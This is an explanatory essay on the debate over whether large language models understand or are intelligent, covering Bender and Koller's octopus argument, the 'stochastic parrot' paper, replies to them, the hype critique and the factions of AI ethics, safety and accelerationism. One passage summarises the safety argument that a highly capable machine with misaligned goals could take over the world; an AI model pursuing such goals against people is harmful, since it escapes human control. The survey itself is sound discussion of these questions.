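# Are large language models really intelligent? The disagreement that divides the AI debate

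## What is disputed, and who disputes it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its makers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. The argument over whether their fluency amounts to intelligence is old by the field's standards, and its usual names come from two papers. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called an LLM a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins up forms of language by probability, without access to meaning. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft, and colleagues reported "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in an LLM. Bender and Bubeck later debated on stage, and the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* framed their disagreement as whether chatbots really understand or only simulate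 understanding.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and Bender describe the company's chatbot, Claude, in very different ways. Askell wrote most of the document that sets out what character Claude should have. In January 2026 a Vox journalist asked Askell whether the document works. Askell wanted "more and better science" on that, but described looking for more nuance and "more understanding in the chatbot's answers" after training. Three months later Bender and Alex Hanna read the interview aloud to an audience in Brooklyn in *LIVE* (2026), an episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Bender said Askell could not see that "this is just making papier-mâché out of lots and lots of text".

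Askell and Bender agree on more than the heated debate suggests. Askell thinks that science fiction about evil machines affects what Claude writes about itself, and Bender told the audience that this much is true. They disagree about what all that text produces. Neither offered much evidence at the event. Askell reported an impression from talking to the system, and Bender offered a metaphor, papier-mâché.

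### How an LLM is made

Training starts with trillions of words of text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a stretch of this text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly reduce the loss on that stretch, then moves on to the next. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

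In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes LLMs as models of how word forms are distributed in text, which people use to produce likely next words repeatedly. This description is accurate for a network that has so far been trained only to predict text. Given a question, such a network may answer it or continue with nine more questions, since either could follow in a real document.

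Companies then train the LLM to answer. They usually start with examples of good replies written by people, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers or ordinary users rate the system's outputs, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and the training program adjusts the LLM's weights to favour outputs with high predicted ratings. Bender stresses how much human work this takes and how little credit it gets. By late 2025 Mercor, a broker of specialised labelling work, was valued at $10 billion, and its workers included doctors, lawyers and physicists.

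Another kind of reinforcement learning requires neither human raters nor worked solutions for the model to copy. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, often writing pages of working, and the training program makes the choices that led to passing attempts more probable.

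Finally, the model can use tools. When it outputs a search query or some code, the software around it runs the query or code and feeds the result back in as more text. Repeating this in a loop, with a goal, produces an agent, which can work through a long task without a person typing each instruction. Tools also make it unclear what "the system" is. A critic may mean the bare network, while a realist may mean the network plus a search engine, a code interpreter and twenty attempts at the task.

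"It only predicts the next word" best describes the first step of training. A finished model still produces one token at a time, by probability, but those probabilities no longer estimate what would come next in a document somebody wrote, because training has shifted them towards whatever earned a reward. I don't think this refutes Bender, who claims that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are at bottom "only manipulating linguistic form", since rewarding a model for the right form may just make it better at producing that form.

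It does mean that the slogan alone settles little. A passed test also settles little, because it shows that the output was right but not how the network arrived at it.

### Five claims in one phrase

Someone who calls LLMs "genuinely intelligent" may mean any of these:

1. They are useful.
2. They do well on tests, including tests that people find hard.
3. Their ability is general, so that it carries over to tasks unlike the ones they trained on.
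4. They understand what the words they process mean.
5. They are conscious: it feels like something to be one.

A program that calculates the likely shape of a protein is useful and scores well, but nobody thinks it is general. Bender uses such cases to argue that the label "AI" creates an illusion, since separate, purpose-built systems do protein folding, chess, translation and chat. That is right for protein folding and chess programs, but less convincing for translation, programming and mathematics, since a single LLM now does all three.

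High scores do not establish generality either, and here Bender's objection has more force. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and crediting a system with a "capability" means extrapolating from those tasks to others. Bender holds that this extrapolation has no support without a theory of how the system gets its answers. Her article also separates three senses of "general": a system may work on data that its developers held back from training, one algorithm may suit many kinds of training data, or a machine may learn as flexibly as a person does. A realist who points to unseen problems that a system has solved has shown generality in the first sense, but a critic who replies that the machine does not learn like a child is denying it in the third.

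Understanding is harder to define, and a person can deny that machines think like us but still believe there is something there to study. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do, and also discusses better ways of measuring machine cognition. Bender and Inie's *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) advises writers to describe a system by what people build it or use it to do, and to avoid "aggrandizing metaphors about cognition". This is a sensible guard against being fooled by fluent text, but a writer who follows it strictly would have no words to report evidence of understanding if any were found.

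The active dispute is over LLMs' test performance, generality and understanding. Capability realism, the view that LLMs have real and growing general problem-solving ability, is a position on the first two, and someone can hold it and still doubt that LLMs understand. Anthropic's document for Claude leaves open whether Claude can suffer, but consciousness is mostly a separate question because a system could solve hard problems without feeling anything.

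### Three groups and what they want

AI ethics critics work on present harms. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), lists bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and energy use among their concerns. On 19 November 2026, the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that regulators should attend to harm to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. According to the station's report, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender also wanted policy debates to centre on people with data centres in their communities and people who lose work "because their boss says a machine can do their job". Those workers can be harmed because their boss believes this, even though the machine may be no good at the job.

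Some in this group want different products as well as different rules. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues for non-conversational systems and for AI as modular infrastructure. Gebru distrusts talk of extinction altogether. In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru interpreted such talk as a coded message that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. On that reading, rules written around extinction risk give more power to the companies.

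Safety researchers focus on catastrophe from highly capable AI. Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with them, sets out their basic argument: it is possible to build, fairly soon, a machine far better than humans at the cognitive skills needed to take over the world, and unless its makers align its goals with human values, it may pursue other goals at our expense. This argument depends only on the machine's abilities and goals, so it applies whether or not the machine is conscious or understands more than those abilities require. Impressive results therefore alarm these researchers. After Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that the methods should carry over to anything "you can definitely test", including building better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

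The group is split on policy. Justen recounts in *A guide to the AI tribes* that a 2023 open letter called for laboratories to pause training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that Yudkowsky thought this too weak and wanted to "shut it all down". Others, many of them close to the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), would rather have a cautious company at the frontier, where it can do safety research and press its rivals to match its commitments. Safety advocates have also argued for domestic regulation and strict controls on chip exports to China.

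Accelerationists expect great benefits from AI and want them quickly. Justen lists their worries: governments may use AI rules to gain power over citizens, large firms may use "safety" to shut out small ones, and every year of delay means deaths that better technology would have prevented. They favor light regulation, and in the United States much of the fight has been over state laws. In July 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and his allies backed a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI; it failed by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money. Accelerationists do not always oppose government power, however. Mike Masnick of Techdirt observed in June 2026 that investors who had accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down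 powerful models were cheering when the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, offered an earlier and different division of the field in 2023, into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers are the safety researchers, and the reformers are the ethics critics, with whom Schneier and Sanders openly side. The warriors only partly match the accelerationists. They talk about national security and competition with China, some from conviction and some for money, and they include heads of large companies who ask for regulation that their smaller rivals could not afford. Schneier and Sanders see the whole dispute as a contest over power and resources. That view explains a good deal about lobbying, but it doesn't help determine whether a given model's ability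 is general.

The table gives the usual position of each group on the five claims. It is a rough generalisation.

| Claim about LLMs | AI ethics critics | Safety researchers | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Often doubtful, or not worth the harm | Yes | Yes, enormously |
| Do well on tests | Yes, but the tests mislead | Yes, and this is a warning | Yes, and this is a promise |
| General ability | No | Yes, and growing | Usually yes, and growing |
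| Understand | No | Often yes; the risk argument does not depend on it | Often yes, seldom argued |
| Conscious | No | Mostly undecided | Mostly undecided |

A person could consistently accept some answers in a column and reject others. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the model inside it understands anything, so a critic could grant that models have general ability and keep nearly every present-day complaint. The answers cluster anyway, which is a reason to ask whether some of them are deep core beliefs (basic views about the nature of things, which rarely change) rather than policy core beliefs (views about a single field, which change slowly).

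Individuals often hold views from more than one camp. Yann LeCun, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, has long doubted that language models alone can reach human-level intelligence, and in a public debate in June 2023 he and Mitchell argued together against the claim that AI threatens human existence. That same year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement on extinction risk but continued to compete with one another. Schneier, in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, dismissed the excitement over one of Anthropic's models, arguing that many smaller models are just as capable. He objected to the marketing but accepted that the model is capable.

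Tasmin Chu's position fits the table least well. In *We are materially and tactically in a bad position* (2026), Chu calls for protest against the AI companies and doubts that their industrial style of mathematics can last. Yet Chu also writes that there is "no denying" that frontier models can produce frontier mathematical research autonomously, and finds the prospect "extraordinarily worrying" because somebody will own the technology that does it.

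## The case that language models have no understanding

Bender's objection is much more basic than Chu's. She argues that a language model cannot understand a sentence, let alone a theorem. The argument is older than ChatGPT and grew out of a 2018 Twitter dispute that began with a blog post, as *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Two years later Bender and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, set it out in a paper that won an award at a leading computational linguistics conference. They had in mind Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, which were small by today's standards, but they held that no amount of extra text would give a model understanding.

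### From form to meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or movements of the mouth or hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this as M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M is then a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), and understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. If someone says "Open the window!", *e* is the string of words, and *i* concerns an actual window in a room that speaker and listener share. An intent can also concern something that isn't physical, such as a bank account or an imaginary world.

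A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays the same whenever people use it. Listeners recover *s* first and then work out *i* from what they know about the speaker and the situation. Suppose a photographer asks a client to "do a Napoleon". The conventional meaning only identifies a French emperor, so the client has to guess that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

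The argument itself is short:

1. To learn what a language means, a system must learn M, or at least C.
2. Both relations have one end outside language.
3. A language model trains only on predicting strings, so its data contain expressions and nothing else.
4. Data that show only one side of the pairs do not carry enough signal to learn the pairing.
5. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it trains on.

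Steps 1 to 3 are definitions plus a fact about how engineers trained these systems. Step 4 is open to dispute. It descends from what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, where grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. Nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more Chinese.

Bender and Koller defend step 4 mostly with thought experiments. In one, engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or examples of what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to execute a program. In another, a model is trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller themselves call these tests "ridiculous". No one could expect the models to pass, because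 the training data leave out the thing being tested.

The case also draws on research into how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and English-learning infants pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from a recording. Children seem to need joint attention to learn a language, meaning that child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. These findings are good evidence about children but weaker evidence about language models, which train on far more language than any child hears and need not learn in the same way.

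### The octopus

The best-known part of the paper is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate desert islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how B will respond to whatever A writes. It notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts and perhaps treats them as interchangeable. Eventually O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

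O handles small talk well, because A and B chat in the evenings mainly for company and any coherent reply serves that purpose. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it replies as B used to reply to similar-looking messages, with "Cool idea, great job!" A may be satisfied with this, but only because A supplies the meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for a way to make them into a weapon. O cannot help, and the bear eats A. Bender and Koller write that O would otherwise have failed the test at this point.

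Bender and Koller use the story to claim that O does not understand English and to predict that its replies will eventually show this. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made only the first kind of claim. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rulebooks, so well that nobody outside can tell he does not know the language. Bender and Koller, by contrast, hold that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", because people keep having new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. When they tried the story's bear example on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

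The prediction is the riskier half. Critics and realists have talked past each other partly because they don't always say which half they are discussing.

### The parrot and the rest of the paper

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "stochastic parrot", which stuck. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning". The claim is based on Bender and Koller's argument and on experiments with BERT, and takes up roughly two of the paper's ten pages.

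Most of the paper is about whether language models had become too big. One section cites earlier researchers' estimates of the money and carbon involved. They estimated that an especially elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that a gain of 0.1 points on a standard translation score could cost $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives, which the sea may cover by 2100, should bear the environmental harm of ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

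The paper also examines training data. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Engineers filtered a different dataset by removing any page that contained a word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual. This also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. The paper recommends collecting no more data than a team can afford to document. Gebru still criticizes the source of the data, and in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) describes the internet as a source that "represents hegemonic views". *Deep Unlearning* reports that Google fired Gebru in 2020 for writing the paper.

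Of the concerns that "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" raises, deception is the most closely related to the parrot metaphor. Readers automatically assume that a person meant a fluent text and can answer for it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated an Arabic post that said "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them." The Hebrew was fluent, so readers could not tell from the text that it was wrong. The paper also warns that extremists could fill message boards with generated posts that seem to come from fellow extremists, and it describes imitating humans as a "bright line" in ethical AI development.

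Very little of this depends on whether step 4 is true, just as a data centre's electricity use doesn't. Even the arrest required only a system that is sometimes wrong and always fluent, with nobody accountable for its output. Gyges complains in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and the other making a bad claim about meaning. That seems a fair description of the paper's structure, whether or not the claim about meaning is bad.

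### Why no score will persuade

In the January 2026 article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender goes beyond language models and criticizes the name of the field. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender says it was a marketing term even then, one that grouped problems as different as programming languages and neural networks and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. The four conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture let them proceed without defending it or defining its terms.

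Bender doesn't think human intelligence offers a firmer standard either. The article calls it an ill-defined concept "based on race science" and on the idea that a single number can represent someone's cognitive abilities. The reference is to *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), in which the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould traced how scientists had used skull measurements and IQ tests to rank races and classes. Bender therefore declines to define AI and writes instead about what people use the idea for.

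This history is a good reason to distrust rankings of minds, and it is relevant to companies that advertise "superintelligence". It is a weaker objection to a narrower claim, such as a report that a system fixed a software bug that was new to it, because that report doesn't use the word "intelligence" or reduce it to a single number.

Together, the two arguments explain why high scores don't persuade Bender. Language models have passed tests for the wrong reasons before. In 2019 Niven and Kao found that BERT's results on a test of argument comprehension fell to chance once they added negated versions of the questions, which balanced out words that had hinted at the answers. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how many words the two shared, and that it scored well below chance on sentences that defeat this shortcut. Bender and Koller's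 rule of thumb, drawn from such cases, is that a crowdsourced test probably contains statistical artefacts if a system's score exceeds the rate at which human annotators agree with one another.

If nobody can find a shortcut that explains a model's success, skeptics can still question whether the task requires understanding. Bender and Koller did this in advance for translation. Researchers had begun training translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to learn from. Bender and Koller admitted that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

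So a model's failure counts as support for the argument, and its success is taken to show that the task was easier than it looked. This follows from the definitions, though it can seem unfair. If understanding is a link between words and the world, counting correct outputs doesn't measure it directly, just as counting the correct sentences in a phrasebook doesn't show that the phrasebook understands French. But because the argument fits either result, it can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

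The advice to avoid human-like wording follows from the same view. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) deny even that a chatbot answers questions. On their account, a report that a model answered 90% of questions correctly misdescribes what happened, even if the figure is right.

Gebru has a more ordinary complaint about scores. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview by Satyanarayana (2026), she calls the field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and says it neglects basic practices, such as keeping a system's training data out of its tests. Researchers can address this complaint, unlike Bender's, by writing new questions and publishing their methods.

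Bender has made the case to general readers with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Their book, *The AI Con* (2025), takes apart inflated claims about AI, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Emily M. Bender*, and its subtitle presents it as a guide to fighting "Big Tech's hype". The two have kept writing together. In *Media*, Bender lists an Italian article from March 2026 with a title about why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so, and a Japanese piece for WIRED with a title predicting that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a machine can raise productivity without understanding anything, as a forklift does.

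Gebru was as firm when speaking to Duran in November 2026. Gebru recalled telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist" and, when asked how anyone could know that, replying that they were asking the wrong person. In Gebru's view, anyone who claims such a god exists should have to show it. Gebru also linked the talk of superintelligence to the companies' plans to go public and to the defence contracts they want. A month earlier, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru had accused the companies' leaders of marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing while lobbying to regulate themselves.

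Gebru is right about who bears the burden of proof for claims about gods. But most capability realists make a smaller claim and offer evidence for it. "Faulty" and "unreliable" also describe performance, which tests can check. A critic who counts failed tests as evidence of unreliability should also give some weight to passed tests.

### Pictures, code and feedback

Gyges's main reply is that the argument no longer describes the systems people use. Gyges writes that every major model since GPT-4 in 2023 has been trained on images as well as text. Reinforcement learning then adds feedback from running code, automated theorem provers and people's ratings of replies. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) likewise argues that "stochastic parrot" applied only to the network produced by next-token training.

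Bender and Koller wrote that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form plus grounding data, to the extent that the data represent people's intents. Colleagues had pointed out that the Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify what output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get "partial grounding" from these tests if its developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

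Companies now do roughly that when they reward a model for code that passes its tests. For Java, whose meaning Bender and Koller define as a function from inputs to outputs, the reply looks decisive. It is also strong for photographs, since Bender and Koller say that a system that has learned the meaning of a human language can answer questions about pictures, and current models do this. Gyges says that either the argument covers only systems trained on string prediction, and so doesn't apply to today's models, or people are applying it beyond its premises.

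Some critics have changed their position. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, a writer who prefers "stochastic flocks" reports "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when describing agents. Bender has not changed hers, and the earlier papers offer two answers.

One answer is that a caption or a rating captures only a small part of what a person meant. That is true, but it makes understanding a matter of degree and leaves room for models to have some. The other answer is in a footnote to the 2021 paper, where Bender and colleagues argue that steering a model towards a topic or style does not give it communicative intent. One way to see the difference, they say, is to ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output. No training data could satisfy this condition, because accountability depends on law and custom. The condition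 also concerns speaking, whereas Bender and Koller define understanding from the listener's side, as working out the intent from the words. A machine might work out what a user wants without being accountable for anything.

Bender also objects to the comparison with people on moral grounds. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender argues that reducing human speech to its observable form, so that a model can seem as good as a person, devalues "what it means to be human". Bender makes a similar objection to one argument that understanding may not require rich sensory experience. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to argue that no single sense is needed to form concepts. In lecture slides from February, Bender (2026) objects that the analogy dehumanises Deafblind people by likening them to something plainly not human.

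The critics also have a stronger, factual answer to the Keller example. Keller learned the word "water" from a teacher who spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. This was joint attention by touch, so she was not learning from form alone.

### Meaning in the company of words

The second reply is that meaning doesn't require a connection to anything outside language. Linguists in the distributional tradition hold that a word's meaning consists at least partly of its pattern of use, so "coconut" and "mango" are related partly because they appear in similar sentences. Other theories hold that an expression's meaning lies in the inferences it supports. Gyges notes that people learn group theory without physical contact with symmetries, and that most people who know what habeas corpus is didn't learn it by being imprisoned.

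In slides for a talk, Bender (2024) grants that words with similar distributions tend to have similar meanings, but adds that distributions also reflect much else, such as social biases, "and nothing like understanding". Bender and Koller make a similar argument about Wittgenstein's slogan "meaning is use". They take "use" to mean what people do with words among other people, which a text corpus only partly records.

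Gyges calls Bender and Koller's argument circular because it defines meaning as something beyond language, observes that the data are linguistic, and so reaches a conclusion already contained in the definition. This is about half right. Their definitions do rule out meaning that consists only of relations between words, but they don't settle whether a system could work out what lies outside language from the language itself. A tracker can learn a lot about a deer from its prints without ever having seen it. Bender and Koller describe the messages between A and B as a projection of the speakers' intents into linguistic form. Whether anyone could recover those intents from the messages is a real question, but Bender and Koller simply declare the task "hopeless".

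Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to supply the missing proof. Nissani describes a community with a set K of N concepts, a set W of N words, and a one-to-one map L from concepts to words. The way its members talk determines a huge table, P, of the probability of each word after each possible context. People learn the concepts and the map, while a language model learns only P.

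A second community might live in a completely different world, with its own set K′ of N concepts, none of them shared with K. Nissani argues that its table P′ could, by coincidence, be practically the same as P. The second community could also use the same words as the first, since the choice of sounds and spellings is arbitrary. Training on text from either community would then produce the same model, and nothing the model learned would determine whether a word names a concept from K or one from K′.

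A small example shows both the appeal of this idea and its difficulty. The sentence "A mip is bigger than a dax" could be about elephants and mice, or about planets and moons. Adding "Daxes go round mips" rules out the animals, and each new sentence eliminates some readings. Nissani needs at least one wholly alien reading to fit every sentence about recipes, tax law and arithmetic, and argues that this is possible by citing the maxim "what exists, is possible". But the existence of our own table shows only that one set of concepts can produce it, not that a completely different set could.

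Even if the second community is possible, it may be extremely improbable, as Nissani allows, and a learner can reasonably prefer a likely reading to such an unlikely one. The argument may also apply to people. Hilary Putnam argued decades ago that even a complete and true theory does not by itself fix what its words refer to, and most philosophers did not conclude that people understand nothing. Nissani would reply that people already have the concepts and language models do not, a claim that experiments on the networks' internal representations now bear on. The proof also assumes that a model trains only on text. If training also paired the word "dog" with photographs of dogs, the training data would differ between the two worlds.

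### What a system can do without understanding

Critics rarely mention that, on Nissani's argument, a model could lack understanding without its text ever showing it. The two communities have the same table of probabilities, so a model that learned the table perfectly would talk as well as a native in both worlds. If this is what the critics mean, they can no longer claim that the octopus would fail when asked for help with the bear, and their thesis sets no limit on the problems a language model can solve in writing.

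Bender and Koller did argue for such a limit, but the evidence on this point has gone against them. GPT-2's useless reply about the bear turned out to reflect the limits of that model rather than of training on text. Gyges cites an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, which explained in 2023 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Its answer was to arrange the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book, lay the laptop flat on top of them, and then add the bottle, with the nail on its cap. Gyges also points to many thousands of test questions about everyday physical tasks, which text-trained models can generally handle, though they don't excel.

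Critics can answer that the internet is full of advice about bears and catapults, whereas O saw only two castaways' messages. They can add that a survival manual contains good advice without understanding any of it. This is a fair defence of the claim about understanding, but it doesn't save the prediction, because Bender and Koller said that the quantity of text was irrelevant. They also assumed that O must either memorise endless replies or grasp the intents behind them, though they had already allowed O to generalise from one word to another, which is neither.

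The other defence, that A supplies all the meaning, explains the catapult case better than the bear case. O's reply about the catapult, "Cool idea, great job!", is satisfying only because A reads meaning into it. But if O sends instructions for lashing the sticks into a spear, and the spear holds off the bear, A's willingness to read meaning into O's messages cannot explain why the design worked.

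A critic can make only the narrower claim and lose very little. Gyges thinks insisting on the broader one does damage, because some harms happen only when the systems work. Students hand in machine-written essays because the essays are often good enough to pass. Gyges also quotes a report that the Chinese government is using language models in minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities. A campaigner who believes such models cannot help with surveillance has no reason to try to stop their use.

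## The case that language models are useful but overhyped

Another group of sceptics focuses on performance and says little about the nature of meaning. They ask how often LLMs are wrong, how well they handle unfamiliar problems, and whether anyone makes money from them. Their position, the hype critique, is that LLMs may be useful but their makers oversell their generality, reliability or economic effect.

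The best-known defenders of this view disagree about what is oversold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, denies that LLMs are reliable and that building bigger ones will produce AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's abilities are growing fast but deny that this will transform the economy quickly. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that training on text can lead to human-level intelligence. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow denies that AI can do the jobs its sellers say it can, or that investment in it can last. The psychologist Steven Pinker hardly discusses products and mainly denies that a highly intelligent machine would be likely to wipe us out. Someone could easily accept his view and reject the other four.

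### Fluent and wrong

Marcus's complaint is older than LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described training a small neural network to copy binary numbers. The training examples were all even numbers, so they ended in 0. When the network received an odd number such as 1111, it tended to output 1110. A person shown the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was "copy". Marcus concluded that such networks do well on cases like those in their training data but badly on cases that differ from them. He favours neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules.

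An LLM trains on so much text that few everyday requests fall outside it. It is less reliable on rare questions, but may still answer them fluently. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model does not get right and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the hallucination rate. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, was 59%. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers to the other 40, and a rate of 4% means only one or two.

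These figures support Marcus's complaint about some leading products. They fit less well with the idea that guessing is built into the technology, since Google's models are LLMs too. But a low rate doesn't prove that a model knows the answers, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The best evidence on agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, comes from Narayanan's team. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) pointed out that "70% accuracy" can describe two very different agents. One succeeds every time on 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. The other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, and if its failures are independent, it will complete ten tasks in a row less than 3% of the time. None of the agent benchmarks the team examined distinguished between the two.

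Besides accuracy, the team therefore measured whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell afterwards that it succeeded, and whether people can repair its failures. Over about two years of new models from three leading companies, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

### From ability to effect

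Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they accept that AI's effects could be large. They claim that AI will change society over decades, as those technologies did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also consider the usual conception of "superintelligence" incoherent.

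The argument separates four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and organisations restructure around what the products can do. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades. His example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could carry power to any part of the building, so they could lay out the floor around an assembly line. That took 40 years and required new training and labour laws.

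Programming shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering something the engineer can answer for. Coding agents speed up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the job. If agents made that third ten times faster and changed nothing else, the job would take 70% as long as before, and even instant code would only cut it to two-thirds. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a study that Ars Technica covered in October found that programmers with agents produced more code but did not ship more software, because people still had to review the code.

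In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stayed flat while the models improved considerably. This is evidence against the expectation that better models would directly raise profits. It is weaker evidence that AI isn't useful, since competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers, and a yes-or-no question doesn't capture growth in AI's effect on profit at companies that had already said yes.

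Narayanan and Kapoor still don't doubt that language models are capable. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told the July audience, and he agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here, namely that today's models could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved again. The critic Audrey Watters dislikes how far the pair have moved since their previous book, *AI Snake Oil*. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) rejects their new label.

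The thesis has two weaknesses. First, it is hard to refute, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) themselves call it "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. Second, it makes an exception for a sudden break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself, which is the case that worries safety researchers. So someone can accept that companies will adopt AI slowly and still doubt that people will stay in control of it.

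Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to test the exception. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a growing gap between tasks whose results a program can check, on which AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Narayanan and Kapoor call this early evidence from two case studies, and it can't support a much stronger claim.

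### Text and the physical world

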